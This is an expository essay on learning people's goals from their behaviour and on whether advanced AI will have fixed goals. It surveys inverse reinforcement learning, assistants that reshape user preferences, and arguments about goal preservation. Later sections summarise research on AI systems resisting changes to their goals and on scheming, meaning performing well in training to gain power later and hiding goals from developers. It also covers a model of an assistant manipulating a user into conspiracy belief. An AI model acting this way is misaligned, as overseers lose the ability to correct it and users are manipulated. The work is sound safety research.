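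Infante and his colleagues' argument, like the anchoring experiments, counts more against the idea that people have a complete set of hidden preferences than against the idea that they have lasting goals. Ana can want for decades to be secure in old age without knowing exactly how she would trade a dinner out this year against a warmer house at eighty.

Researchers could learn more by letting people lock up their savings again when a locked account matures. A new client gives up little on the day she opens the account, especially if she deposits only a few pesos. A year later, she has a year's savings that she could spend that day. If she locks them up again, she has put the distant goal first when present bias should be strongest. If she takes the money, it would help to know whether she buys what she was saving for, such as a sewing machine.

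## Learning the goals of people who are short-sighted or change their minds

Programs that recommend videos, posts or purchases need to estimate what each person wants. They usually base the estimate on past choices, which works badly for someone who often acts against her own plans. Suppose Ana is saving for a house but keeps taking money out for weekends away. A program that assumed she always acts to maximise a fixed goal would infer that she prefers the weekends to the house, and might offer her more of them. Its designers might never notice the mistake, because the program could still predict her spending very well.

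### Inferring goals from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, it starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A common version works like this:

1. The researcher lists the utility functions a person might have and gives each a starting probability.
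2. She assumes a rule for how people turn a utility function into choices.
3. For each utility function, the program calculates how likely the person's actual choices would be under that rule.
4. It raises the probability of the utility functions that made those choices likely and lowers the probability of the others.

Researchers usually assume that people pick the best option apart from random mistakes. In the most common form of this rule, known as Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice is proportional to

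e^(α·U)

where U is the expected utility of that choice and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If α is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the best option.

Suppose the program considers only two possibilities, that Ana gets one more unit of utility from a vegetarian café than from a doughnut shop, or the reverse. With an α of 1, she would go to her favourite 73% of the time. If she goes to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, the probability of those three choices is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.144 if she prefers doughnuts, and 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.053 if she prefers the café. If the program started by giving the two possibilities equal probability, it now gives a 73% probability to her preferring doughnuts.

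After thirty meals in the same proportions, that probability would be over 99.99%. If Ana actually prefers the café but gives in whenever she passes the doughnut shop, more data only raises the probability the program assigns to the wrong answer. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices, unlike a bias that always pushes in the same direction.

### The café and the doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that allows for false beliefs and for people who reverse their own plans. They used hyperbolic discounting, which divides a benefit d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how strongly the person discounts. This can produce the same kind of reversal as the beta-delta model.

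In their main example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, even though another branch of the same shop is closer to where she started. To see how this could happen, suppose this person, Ana, gets 10 units of utility from the café and 5 from a doughnut, k is 1, and she starts three steps from the nearer doughnut shop, four from the farther one and six from the café.

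| | Value when she sets out | Value at the door of the farther doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 5 ÷ (1 + 3) = 1.25 | |
| Farther doughnut shop | 5 ÷ (1 + 4) = 1.00 | 5 ÷ (1 + 0) = 5.00 |
| Café | 10 ÷ (1 + 6) = 1.43 | 10 ÷ (1 + 2) = 3.33 |

She sets out for the café because she values it most, but at the door of the doughnut shop she values the doughnut more. If we ignore the delay, the café is always worth twice as much to her as the doughnut.

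If Ana had wanted a doughnut all along and knew about both shops, she would have gone to the nearer one. If she had consistently wanted the café, she would have walked on. A standard model therefore has to treat this walk as a random mistake. The program that Evans and colleagues built instead infers that she did not foresee the temptation. In that case, she must value the café more than a doughnut, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist.

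Someone with the same tastes who did foresee the temptation might take a longer route to avoid the shop, as people did in the navigation experiments on commitment. If there were no such route, she might go straight to the nearer doughnut shop because she would expect to eat a doughnut anyway. A program that looked only at where she ate could then infer that she loved doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues also gave their program data on three meals eaten by the same person, who went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The program calculated a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café. A model without such reversals inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and had to treat her visit to the café as random error.

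When 50 people saw the same three meals, 54% of them thought she preferred the café. That is close to the program's estimate, but it is only 27 people, and we might easily get 27 out of 50 if everyone had guessed. Two other experiments compared people's explanations in more detail:

- *With background.* The researchers told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. These people gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or, for the longer route, avoiding it.
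- *Without background.* Another 71 people wrote their own explanations of one of the two walks. They mentioned temptation less often than mistaken beliefs or a preference for one shop over the other. One suggested that the walker did not know there was a closer doughnut shop. The program and the participants agreed on the three most likely of four kinds of explanation.

People seem to allow for weakness of will when they work out what someone wants, especially if they know something about her. But this doesn't show that their conclusions are right, and Evans and colleagues say researchers need a better standard than human opinion. Their program also treats a person's undiscounted values as her preferences, a kind of correction that Infante and his colleagues reject.

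### Behaviour alone can't separate goals from planning

Evans and colleagues could infer a preference for the café because they had specified in advance the kinds of mistake people might make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program could learn without such assumptions. They describe a person with two parts, a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which is whatever procedure turns her wants into actions. Together they produce her policy π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

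p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a program that already knows all of π, which is far more than anyone could learn by watching a person. The program still can't work out R, because many combinations of wants and planning give the same π. Two of them fit Ana's walk equally well:

| | What she wants | How she plans | On setting out | At the shop door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wants to eat well | Café 10, doughnut 5 | Discounts delayed benefits and picks the *highest* value | Café (1.43) | Doughnut (5.00) |
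| Ana hates both, the café most | Café −10, doughnut −5 | Discounts in the same way and picks the *lowest* value | Café (−1.43) | Doughnut (−5.00) |

In the second row, Ana is trying as hard as she can to get what she doesn't want. In other odd combinations, she wants each thing she does at the moment she does it, so she never makes a mistake, or she wants nothing and walks around out of habit. Any reward function fits her behaviour if we combine it with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π.

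These combinations make identical predictions, so watching Ana in more situations would not help to choose between them. But the choice affects how to help her. An assistant that accepted the first row would suggest a route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, while one that accepted the second would try to keep her away from both places.

It is natural to reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the explanation, and argue that this doesn't solve the problem:

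1. Any combination that fits Ana's behaviour can be used to reproduce it, so no combination can be much simpler than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. We can turn that description into the explanation that she wants whatever she does by adding a line or two of code. That explanation is therefore about as simple as any could be.
3. We can turn the sensible explanation into the reversed one by adding two minus signs, so those two are about equally simple.
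4. The sensible explanation is probably more complex than the one in which she wants whatever she does, because it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are.

The first three steps hold for any programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why anchors seem to affect the price of chocolates more than the price of wine. They also note that views of what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. But the third step alone is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to determine whether Ana wants something or wants to avoid it.

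People often agree about what someone else wants. Nobody seriously believes, for instance, that Ana is trying to make herself miserable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, and that programs will need some too. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which goals a person is likely to have. The designer's view of human reasoning therefore partly determines which goals a program finds. If she assumes present bias, the program may conclude that someone who really loves doughnuts prefers vegetarian food but gives in to temptation.

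### Modelling people who plan only a little way ahead

The designer could give the program a list of known biases, as Evans and colleagues did, but the program might infer the wrong goals whenever a person had a bias not on the list. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption, that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. This would make the reversed explanation implausible, since someone who worked hard to get what she hated would not be using her effort well. It would also give more weight to choices Ana had thought about for longer.

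They claim only that this assumption may avoid the problem. It might not explain every bias. Refusing to think past a large loss saves effort, but it is less obvious how taking $100 today saves effort when Ana already knows she could have $120 next month. Armstrong and Mindermann had also considered whether biases might be efficient in the environments where humans evolved. They thought this idea would be extremely hard to apply and wrongly assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

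A model of limited planning can still work well in simple settings. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that a person plans as follows:

1. She thinks through a limited number of possible situations, and the limit varies from one occasion to the next.
2. She starts to carry out a partial plan that leads to one of the more promising situations she has found.
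3. She plans again when she reaches the end of the partial plan or when something unexpected happens.

One of their tests is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one example, the player wants the blue gem. She uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to it, but she needed to collect two other keys first, so she can no longer reach it. The program still infers that she wants the blue gem, because opening that door makes sense for someone who did not plan far enough ahead. Some earlier methods could not do this because they assumed that people can always achieve their goals.

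The program keeps many guesses at once, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It extends a plan only when the player has reached the end of it, so it doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every possible goal in advance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program's guesses with those of eight people, who saw ten sequences of moves, including six in which the player took an inefficient route or failed. The program's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average guesses. The correlation was 0.51 for a standard model with random mistakes, even though the researchers had given that model advance information about the moves. In one sequence, the player picked up a key, then turned back for another one. Both the people and the program then changed their guess about which gem she wanted. The standard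 model still favoured the first gem because it treated turning back as a random error.

Eight people is a small sample, but the program also did fairly well when five people supplied the moves themselves. Three-quarters of the way through, it ranked the correct goal first 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a game of building words from lettered blocks, which had five.

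Most of Ana's goals are harder to infer than which colour of gem a player wants. The program chooses from a short list of final goals, but, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, people can have endlessly many goals, some of which are means to others. The program also treats the player's goal as fixed throughout. If Ana enrolled in a nursing course and then left, the program could model this as a bad plan or a failed one, but not as a change of mind.

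### When an assistant can change what someone wants

Suppose Ana is worried about her health and asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for fast food. Months later, she tells it to forget what she said and order her a burger. If she is only tempted, the doughnut example suggests her first request is a better guide to what she wants. But if she has come to care less about her health, it is not clear why her old opinion should count for more than her new one.

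*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example and adds that the assistant might have caused the change. If its designers trained it to maximise Ana's future satisfaction, it might learn that calming her worries about health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up happy with her diet and with the assistant, although she would have been horrified if she had known at the start what would happen.

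Their model replaces the single reward function R with a family of them, R_θ, where θ (theta) stands for anything about the person that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the assistant can change θ as well as the outside world, so Ana may evaluate the same meal differently before and after a conversation with the assistant. If no single way of behaving is best according to every R_θ she could have, the designer has to decide which of these reward functions should count.

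In the simplest example, an assistant can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob gives this a score of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives it +100. Suppose that showing him nothing scores 0. If we use the score that Bob would give at each moment, the total after n steps of conspiracy theories is

−100 + 100·(n − 1) = 100·(n − 2)

This is positive from the third step onwards, so an assistant that planned at least three steps ahead would convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a fairly general version of this result for a simple class of cases with two versions of a person. If the changed version can be more satisfied on average than the original could ever be, an assistant that maximises satisfaction at each moment will change the person whenever it plans far enough ahead.

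They compare eight standards that a designer might use:

| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | The assistant gains by making her easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so the assistant has even more reason to change her |
| Initial | The person's at the start | She can't change her mind, and may be unhappy for years |
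| Natural shifts | Those she would have had over time without the assistant | The assistant can't help her improve on those values, and may still influence her in ways she comes to dislike |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the assistant must not alter how her wants develop | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| Myopic | The person's at the present moment, with no thought for later ones | The assistant is less capable, and may still use clickbait, which works at once and does harm later |
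| Privileged | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose that version, and serving it may turn the person into a different one |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version she could become, none of which may do worse than if the assistant did nothing | A single version that objects can rule out any help |

An assistant that listens only to a person's original self can serve her badly, even though it gains nothing from changing her opinion. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he never gets started. An assistant that follows his initial wishes motivates him to become one. He then finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

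At the other extreme, an assistant that has to satisfy every version of Bob can't show him any conspiracy theories, because the original Bob objects. That sounds right for Bob, but suppose Ana's assistant could persuade her to practise the piano, which she dislikes at first and loves later, with the same scores of −100 and +100. Many people would think the assistant had done her a favour. Since the scores are the same in both cases, we can't use them to decide which kind of influence is acceptable.

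One difference might be whether the person wanted to change. A student who aspires to love classical music is trying to acquire a value she doesn't yet have, while Bob never asked to believe in conspiracies. In this model, people evaluate events but can't directly evaluate a change from one set of values to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and think a model that included preferences about such changes might better distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation.

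Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each standard can fail but not how often it would. In these examples, the assistant already knows everything about how the person's wants work, so the difficulty isn't just a lack of information, and better methods of inferring goals would not remove it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends who change their minds even without a theory of how to do it.

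### Giving each version of a person some weight

Carroll and colleagues cite several people, including the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, on what counts as welfare for someone whose self changes. A compromise would be to give a weight to each of Ana's past, present and future selves, then choose the option with the highest weighted average of how much each self values it.

L. A. Paul discusses the choice to become a parent. Suppose that before having a child, Ana scores life with a child at 4 and life without one at 7, but afterwards she scores them at 9 and 3. If both selves have equal weight, having a child scores 6.5 and not having one scores 5. If her later self has only a quarter of the weight, the scores are 5.25 and 6, so she should not have a child. The answer changes when the later self's weight rises above one third.

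This avoids letting one moment of her life decide everything, but someone has to choose the weights, and the scores don't determine them. The calculation also works only if a 9 from Ana the parent means the same as a 9 from her earlier self. If she never has a child, the self who would have scored parenthood at 9 never exists, and it is unclear why that self should have any weight.

This is harder when the assistant can influence people. If the version of Bob who believes in conspiracies has more than half the weight, showing him conspiracy theories still scores higher than not showing them. A designer could give less weight to selves that the assistant created, but she would need to know which changes the assistant caused, and she might also ignore a version of Ana who was glad to have learned the piano.

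### Following the norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards appropriate to their social role instead of trying to satisfy preferences. A general-purpose assistant would try to live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and the people it affects would negotiate and agree on what that ideal requires. Similarly, a human professional such as a financial adviser still has duties to her client when he is in a reckless mood.

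Such a standard could forbid an assistant from manipulating Bob, and no one would have to decide which Bob is right. It could also give Ana's assistant a procedure, such as reminding her of her earlier request before ordering the burger.

But people would have to agree on the standards, and the standards would have to be specific enough to settle hard cases. Most people would probably accept that a good assistant respects its user's wishes and keeps its promises to her. When Ana asks for the burger, these principles conflict, and it is not obvious from the idea of a good assistant which is more important. The assistant would also still need to infer people's goals because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is supposed to help.

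### Protecting people's power to pursue many goals

Another proposal is to stop guessing which goals a person has and protect her ability to pursue whatever goals she might have. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue for this partly because people's preferences change and can't be identified from behaviour. In their model, a goal is a set of situations that a person might want to bring about. Her power depends on how likely she is to succeed at each possible goal if she tries:

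power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

Here C₁ is Ana's probability of achieving the first possible goal, C₂ her probability of achieving the second, and so on. If she has two possible goals and is certain to achieve whichever she chooses, her power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1. If she has four but only a 50% chance of achieving whichever she chooses, her power is log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0. Squaring the probabilities makes a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones.

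An assistant with this objective wouldn't need to know whether Ana would choose to buy a house, retrain or move abroad. It might help her to maintain her savings and keep her qualifications up to date, since these would be useful in each case. It would also have no direct reason to make her want something easier, because the formula includes every possible goal and doesn't depend on which one she has. This is an advantage over most of the standards that Carroll and colleagues tested.

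The later version of the proposal, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives a similar formula from a list of principles and gives less value to goals that take longer to reach. Both versions give extra weight to the people with the least power, so an assistant has little reason to help one person at everyone else's expense.

But the formula treats all possible goals equally, so the result depends on how the designer lists them. If the list has one entry for staying close to one's child and eight for holidays in different resorts, losing access to seven of the resorts could reduce Ana's power more than losing contact with her child. A designer could avoid this by giving more weight to the goals that matter most to people, but would then have to find out which goals those are.

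The assistant also needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal, because Ana's chance of success depends partly on how well she plans. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can infer such a model from behaviour alone. So although the proposal avoids inferring what Ana wants now, it still needs an assumption about how she acts on her goals.

People also give up options on purpose. If Ana locks up her savings, she can do less this year but is more likely to have a house later. An assistant that only protected her power would compare the number of goals the lock put out of reach with the number it made more likely, and ignore how much she wanted the house. *A Fair Objective* argues that such an assistant would follow orders, since people can achieve more when their instructions work, so Ana could perhaps tell it to lock the account. But if she asked it in November to unlock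 the account, it would probably agree, because unlocking it would give her more options.

The 2026 paper's working hypothesis is that an AI system can be both useful and safe without knowing anyone's actual goals. The paper analyses simple, idealised situations and leaves tests of the approach to a companion paper.

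## Must more capable agents have fixed long-term goals?

Many arguments about advanced AI assume that a sufficiently capable system will have one goal and keep it. In 2022 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, asked on an online forum why anyone should expect this, since people manage without it. He described several assumptions that he kept finding together in work on AI alignment:

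- The system has a single final goal.
- Nothing in the system's own workings ever changes that goal.
- The outermost process in the system looks for whatever best serves the goal, or the system at least behaves as if it did.
- This outer process decides which of the system's abilities to use, and when. A chess routine might aim at checkmate, for example, but the outer process decides whether the system plays chess at all.

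Nostalgebraist compared the outer process to a wrapper around everything else the system can do. Ana doesn't obviously have one. She can cook, bargain with a landlord and learn anatomy, but she would struggle to name a single goal that determines which of these she does next. Nostalgebraist thought an AI system might, like him, be unsure about morality and open to persuasion.

If people have no wrapper, an agent can be as capable as a person without one. We can't infer from this what engineers will probably build, or whether a system much more capable than any person would still lack one. One participant in the discussion thought it coherent to expect that the first very powerful systems would have no single final goal and that later ones would.

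### Why an agent would protect its goal

Suppose someone offers Mahatma Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows what he would do after taking it. AI researchers use this example to argue that an agent with a goal about the future has a reason to keep that goal.

Suppose a machine wants as many trees as possible and can plant 100 a day for ten days. On the first day, someone offers it 50 extra trees if it lets them replace its goal that evening. From then on, it would want cakes and bake 100 a day.

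| What the machine adds up | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Trees on the first day | 100 | 150 |
| Trees on the first two days | 200 | 150 |
| Trees on all ten days | 1,000 | 150 |
| Each day's results, scored by the goal it has that day | 1,000 | 150 + 900 = 1,050 |

If the agent cares about all ten days, it refuses, because accepting would mean 850 fewer trees. It also refuses if it looks only two days ahead. If it discounts the future, it refuses whenever its daily discount factor is above about one third, and a factor of one third would make an agent extremely impatient. So an agent doesn't need a long horizon to protect its goal overnight, but it has a reason to do so only while there is something left to achieve.

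The argument also depends on how engineers design the agent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others suggest building systems that are uncertain about their own objective and try to learn it from people. Correcting such a system gives it evidence about what its objective should have been, so it could switch from trees to cakes without resisting. It might still resist a change to its rule for learning from people.

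Nostalgebraist accepted that an agent with a fixed goal and a wrapper would protect its goal, but asked why an agent would have that structure.

### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goal at all. They are criticising part of the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which we can predict some of a superintelligent system's instrumental goals without knowing its final ones, because things like money and computing power help with almost any aim. Supporters of the thesis usually include keeping the same final goal among these instrumental goals.

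Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button today. She doesn't press it, so she paints on the first day and stops on the second because she no longer wants a blue wall. Southan and colleagues argue that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time. They claim only that an AI system that dropped its goals in this way would not be making a mistake about means and ends. They don't predict that AI systems will do this, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

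Critics reply that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be unless she presses the button. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say that an agent normally has to make sure it will have the means it needs later, but not when what it will lack is the goal itself. By the time Marian leaves the wall half painted, she no longer wants it to be blue, so stopping doesn't frustrate any goal she has.

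Another criticism concerns what the agent is trying to maximise. Let V₀ be the scoring rule that the tree-planting machine has on the first day, and Vₜ the rule it has t days later. It could add up its results in either of these ways:

V₀(x₀) + V₀(x₁) + … + V₀(x₉)

V₀(x₀) + V₁(x₁) + … + V₉(x₉)

The first sum counts only trees, so the machine protects its goal. Under the second, shown in the last row of the table, it does better to accept a change of goal. It would do better still to adopt a goal that is bound to succeed, such as wanting the sun to rise. A similar problem arose for an assistant that maximises a person's satisfaction at each moment, because it gains by making her easier to please. One of the paper's authors replied that the timing argument relies on neither sum, because abandoning a goal can be free of error without satisfying anything.

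The critics seem right about the goals that worry people most. If Marian wants the wall to be blue on Tuesday, she presumably wants this whatever her interests will be by then. But some goals can lapse without any loss. Ana could stop liking cake tomorrow and miss nothing. Williams similarly thought that some desires matter only if we assume we will be alive. Yet Ana would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about her child, even if she knew she wouldn't mind afterwards. So to tell whether a rational agent will protect a final goal, we also need to know whether it wants the result even if it will no longer have the goal by then.

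### Conflict between earlier and later goals

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, answered nostalgebraist's question about where fixed goals would come from by imagining a woman, Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. One self keeps turning a switch on and the other keeps turning it off.

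Suppose human Alice and werewolf Alice each have ten hours. Each spends four hours undoing the other's work and six on her own projects. The other then undoes four hours of that work, so only two hours' worth lasts. If they agreed to leave each other's projects alone, each would have ten hours of lasting work. Once human Alice is capable enough, she might also chain up the werewolf, cure herself, or agree with the werewolf to become a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals.

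Both versions gain from ending the conflict, although they disagree about whose goals should win. An agent can therefore want stable goals before it has them. Bensinger thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky expects roughly this. An AI system's goals would start out unstable, then become more stable as the system modifies itself or as training continues, because agents with stable goals get better results.

Ana does a mild version of this when she locks up her savings in January so she can't spend them in November. She can't do much more, because she can't rewrite her own brain. A machine might be able to edit its own code, so the fact that people live with unsettled goals is weak evidence that a machine would.

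But Alice has two lasting sets of goals that conflict. The werewolf wants the same things every month, so human Alice knows what it will want. If Ana's goals will change slowly in a direction she can't foresee, she doesn't know what kind of later self she would be bargaining with. And if at each age she cares mainly about her life at that age, her earlier and later selves have less reason to conflict.

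Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejected the idea that an agent has one objective waiting to become stable. He thinks that learning systems acquire many values, each of which matters more in some situations than in others, and that they can add new ones as follows:

1. A system meets a situation that its existing values don't cover. For example, a person who believes in being kind and not stealing has to choose between two charities.
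2. It tries out a new value that would settle the question, such as maximising total happiness.
3. It notices that the new value would also overrule the old ones in familiar situations, perhaps by approving of a theft.
4. It changes the new value, limits it to certain situations or gives it up.

Pope thinks people do this in moral philosophy, and that learning systems in general would do something similar. He also thinks an AI system's values could partly overlap with ours, so a small mismatch wouldn't have to be disastrous. His account is close to Richardson's view that people reason about final goals by making them more specific.

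Pope's account still leaves some pressure towards fixed goals, because old values resist losing their influence. He also agrees that if the parts of an agent were rational enough, they should settle on a joint policy that looks as though it came from a single utility function.

An agent whose goals keep shifting could also be dangerous. Another participant pointed out that such an agent would still pursue most of the instrumental goals that are useful for any purpose, just as Ana might save for twenty years even though her reason for saving kept changing. But if Ana spent each year's savings on whatever interested her that year, she would never have much. An agent with shifting goals accumulates money or power only if it plans far enough ahead at each stage for them to be useful, or if it values them for their own sake.

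### Why people accept changes in their goals

If people reasoned about all their goals as Gandhi does about the pill, Ana would try to stop her goals from changing. But most people think it is normal, and often good, for their goals to change as they grow older. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes attributes this attitude to approval reward, an immediate good feeling. He thinks this feeling also keeps people working on long plans.

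Byrnes asks what effects a desire has. Someone who wants to cure cancer may act on that desire and cure it. An agent that judged its desires only by such results would want to keep them until it succeeded. Byrnes thinks people mostly judge their desires in another way. If Ana's friends and heroes would admire her for wanting to become a nurse, her brain rewards her for having that desire, so she can be proud of it whether or not she ever becomes one. If the people she admires respect those who grow and change, she will be glad to change too.

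Byrnes acknowledges that people don't welcome every change. They approve of growth and disapprove of brainwashing, and they judge which is which by the standards they have at the time. He also mentions ways approval can make goals last. Someone's goals affect whom she admires, and the people she admires affect which goals she is proud of. And if she wants to impress a real person next year, she has a reason to keep that desire until then.

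Byrnes expects different things from different kinds of AI system:

- *Language models.* They learn largely by imitating people, so they behave to some extent as if they had approval reward. Pessimists expect this to break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't think language models will lead to human-level general intelligence.
- *Agents trained by reinforcement learning.* They will have no approval reward unless programmers put it in, and he says nobody knows how to do that. He expects advanced AI to be of roughly this kind.
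- *Utility maximisers.* He thinks that approval reward can't be fitted into the usual models of such agents in a way that would have the effects it has in people.

He thinks an agent without approval reward wouldn't become more relaxed about changes to its reward function even if its designers made them often, because at any given time it would have some desires and want to protect them.

However, he doesn't expect such an agent to have only one goal. An agent that wanted both X and Y could get more X if it stopped wanting Y, but Byrnes thinks it would probably divide its time between them. Suppose its utility is log(X) + log(Y) and it has ten hours, each of which produces one unit of X or Y. Spending five hours on each gives a utility of log 25, while spending nine on one and one on the other gives log 9. The agent can keep both desires indefinitely and be content. So Byrnes expects advanced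 AI to have fixed goals, as in nostalgebraist's list, but not necessarily just one.

His explanation relies on an unconfirmed account of the brain, and people might accept change for simpler reasons. They may not see it coming, as the research on the end-of-history illusion suggests, or they may have no way to stop it. Ana's refusal to take the pill that would make her stop loving her child doesn't help us choose between explanations. She may be thinking of the child's future, as Gandhi thinks of the people he would kill, or she may be imagining how appalled her friends would be. People who care little about approval would be a better test, because if Byrnes is right, they should protect their goals more than other people do.

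Giving machines approval reward might not make them safe either, and Byrnes has strong doubts that it would work. One reader of his post reported replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character they chose, and then feeling proud of selfish acts. A machine might also learn to choose whose approval it seeks.

### How training could produce long-term goals

Gandhi's reasoning applies to agents that already care about the future. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) considers how an AI system might acquire goals that extend beyond an episode, which he defines as the period whose results training directly pressures the system to care about.

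Developers can easily misjudge how long an episode is. Suppose that each day an agent can either take 1 point or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Always giving earns 10 points a day instead of 1, but the agent has to give up a point today to help tomorrow's agent. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and others in which simple agents trained by one common method learned to take the point. With another method, agents sometimes learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though that method was supposed to ignore rewards from later days.

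Carlsmith describes three ways in which a system might acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode:

- *Before it understands its training.* Developers reward a system for collecting gold coins, and it learns to want as many coins as possible over all time. It doesn't yet know that there are other episodes, so this goal leads to the same behaviour as wanting coins now.
- *After it understands its training.* A system that does scientific work gradually becomes curious about the whole universe.
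- *Because the goal improves its scores.* A system with a distant goal might perform well so that nobody changes the goal before it can act on it. If so, training could strengthen the distant goal because of the good performance.

One argument for the first two is that goals don't usually come with time limits. A system that has five minutes to solve a maths problem might still want someone to solve it afterwards. But if it spends those minutes writing to people to ask them to solve it this century, it will get a low score. Developers can also offer the system fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and penalise it if it accepts. This works best before the system understands that it is in training, because afterwards it might refuse the offer in order to hide what it wants.

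The third way has another problem. Training changes a system in tiny steps, and each step has to improve its score. Carlsmith gives the analogy of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to the connections in his brain seems likely to make him devote himself to the distant future instead. Carlsmith doesn't rule out such a shift in a trained system, because training can produce results by routes that nobody expected.

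Reflection could also give a system longer-term goals. People evolved a mix of habits, impulses and desires, and a few who thought hard about ethics concluded that they really wanted to improve the very distant future. A system with various vague inclinations towards gold coins might similarly decide that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time.

Carlsmith thinks this analogy illustrates a possibility but doubts that it works as a prediction. Some people are not inclined to reflect in this way but can still do difficult work. Those who do reflect often choose short-term goals. He also worries that many people in AI alignment care unusually strongly about the distant future and may assume that any rational agent would eventually agree with them.

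Overall, he estimates that if developers used standard methods to train a goal-directed system somewhat more capable than a person on long, varied tasks, there would be about a 25% chance that it performed well in training largely to gain power later. He calls the figure rough and subjective.

### Work that people can judge when it is finished

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, that developers might not need systems with long-term goals, even if they could build them. People can judge a bridge design, a program or a scientific paper on its own merits, but they can't judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman call the first kind of goal short-term and the second long-term, so their distinction is partly about how soon people can check the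 result.

They argue that AI could take control from people only if two hypotheses were true. The first is that there will be powerful systems with long-term goals. The second is that, in several important fields, *only* systems with such goals will be powerful. They accept the first for the sake of argument and doubt the second. If the second is false, people could use short-term systems to compete with any long-term one. For example, they imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI.

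Several of their reasons concern long horizons:

- *Prediction.* The further ahead we look, the less a sophisticated forecast improves on a simple one. Complex weather models are much better than historical averages for the next few days, but not for a day several months away.
- *Training.* A system that receives a reward only at the end of a long task gets little useful feedback. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, about 35% of attempts survive ten steps, but only 0.5% survive fifty.
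- *Short-term scores.* Training a system on separate tasks gives it no reason to sacrifice one for the next. The language model GPT-3 could have made its text very easy to predict by repeating one word forever, at the cost of a few unlikely words at the start. It didn't, because its training scored each word separately on text that people had written.

Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. Barak and Edelman think the executives would have scored much higher if success at long-term strategy depended mainly on processing information quickly. But companies also choose leaders for experience and social skills. The more of these qualities they look for, the lower their leaders' average test score will be, even if a higher score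 always makes someone a better leader.

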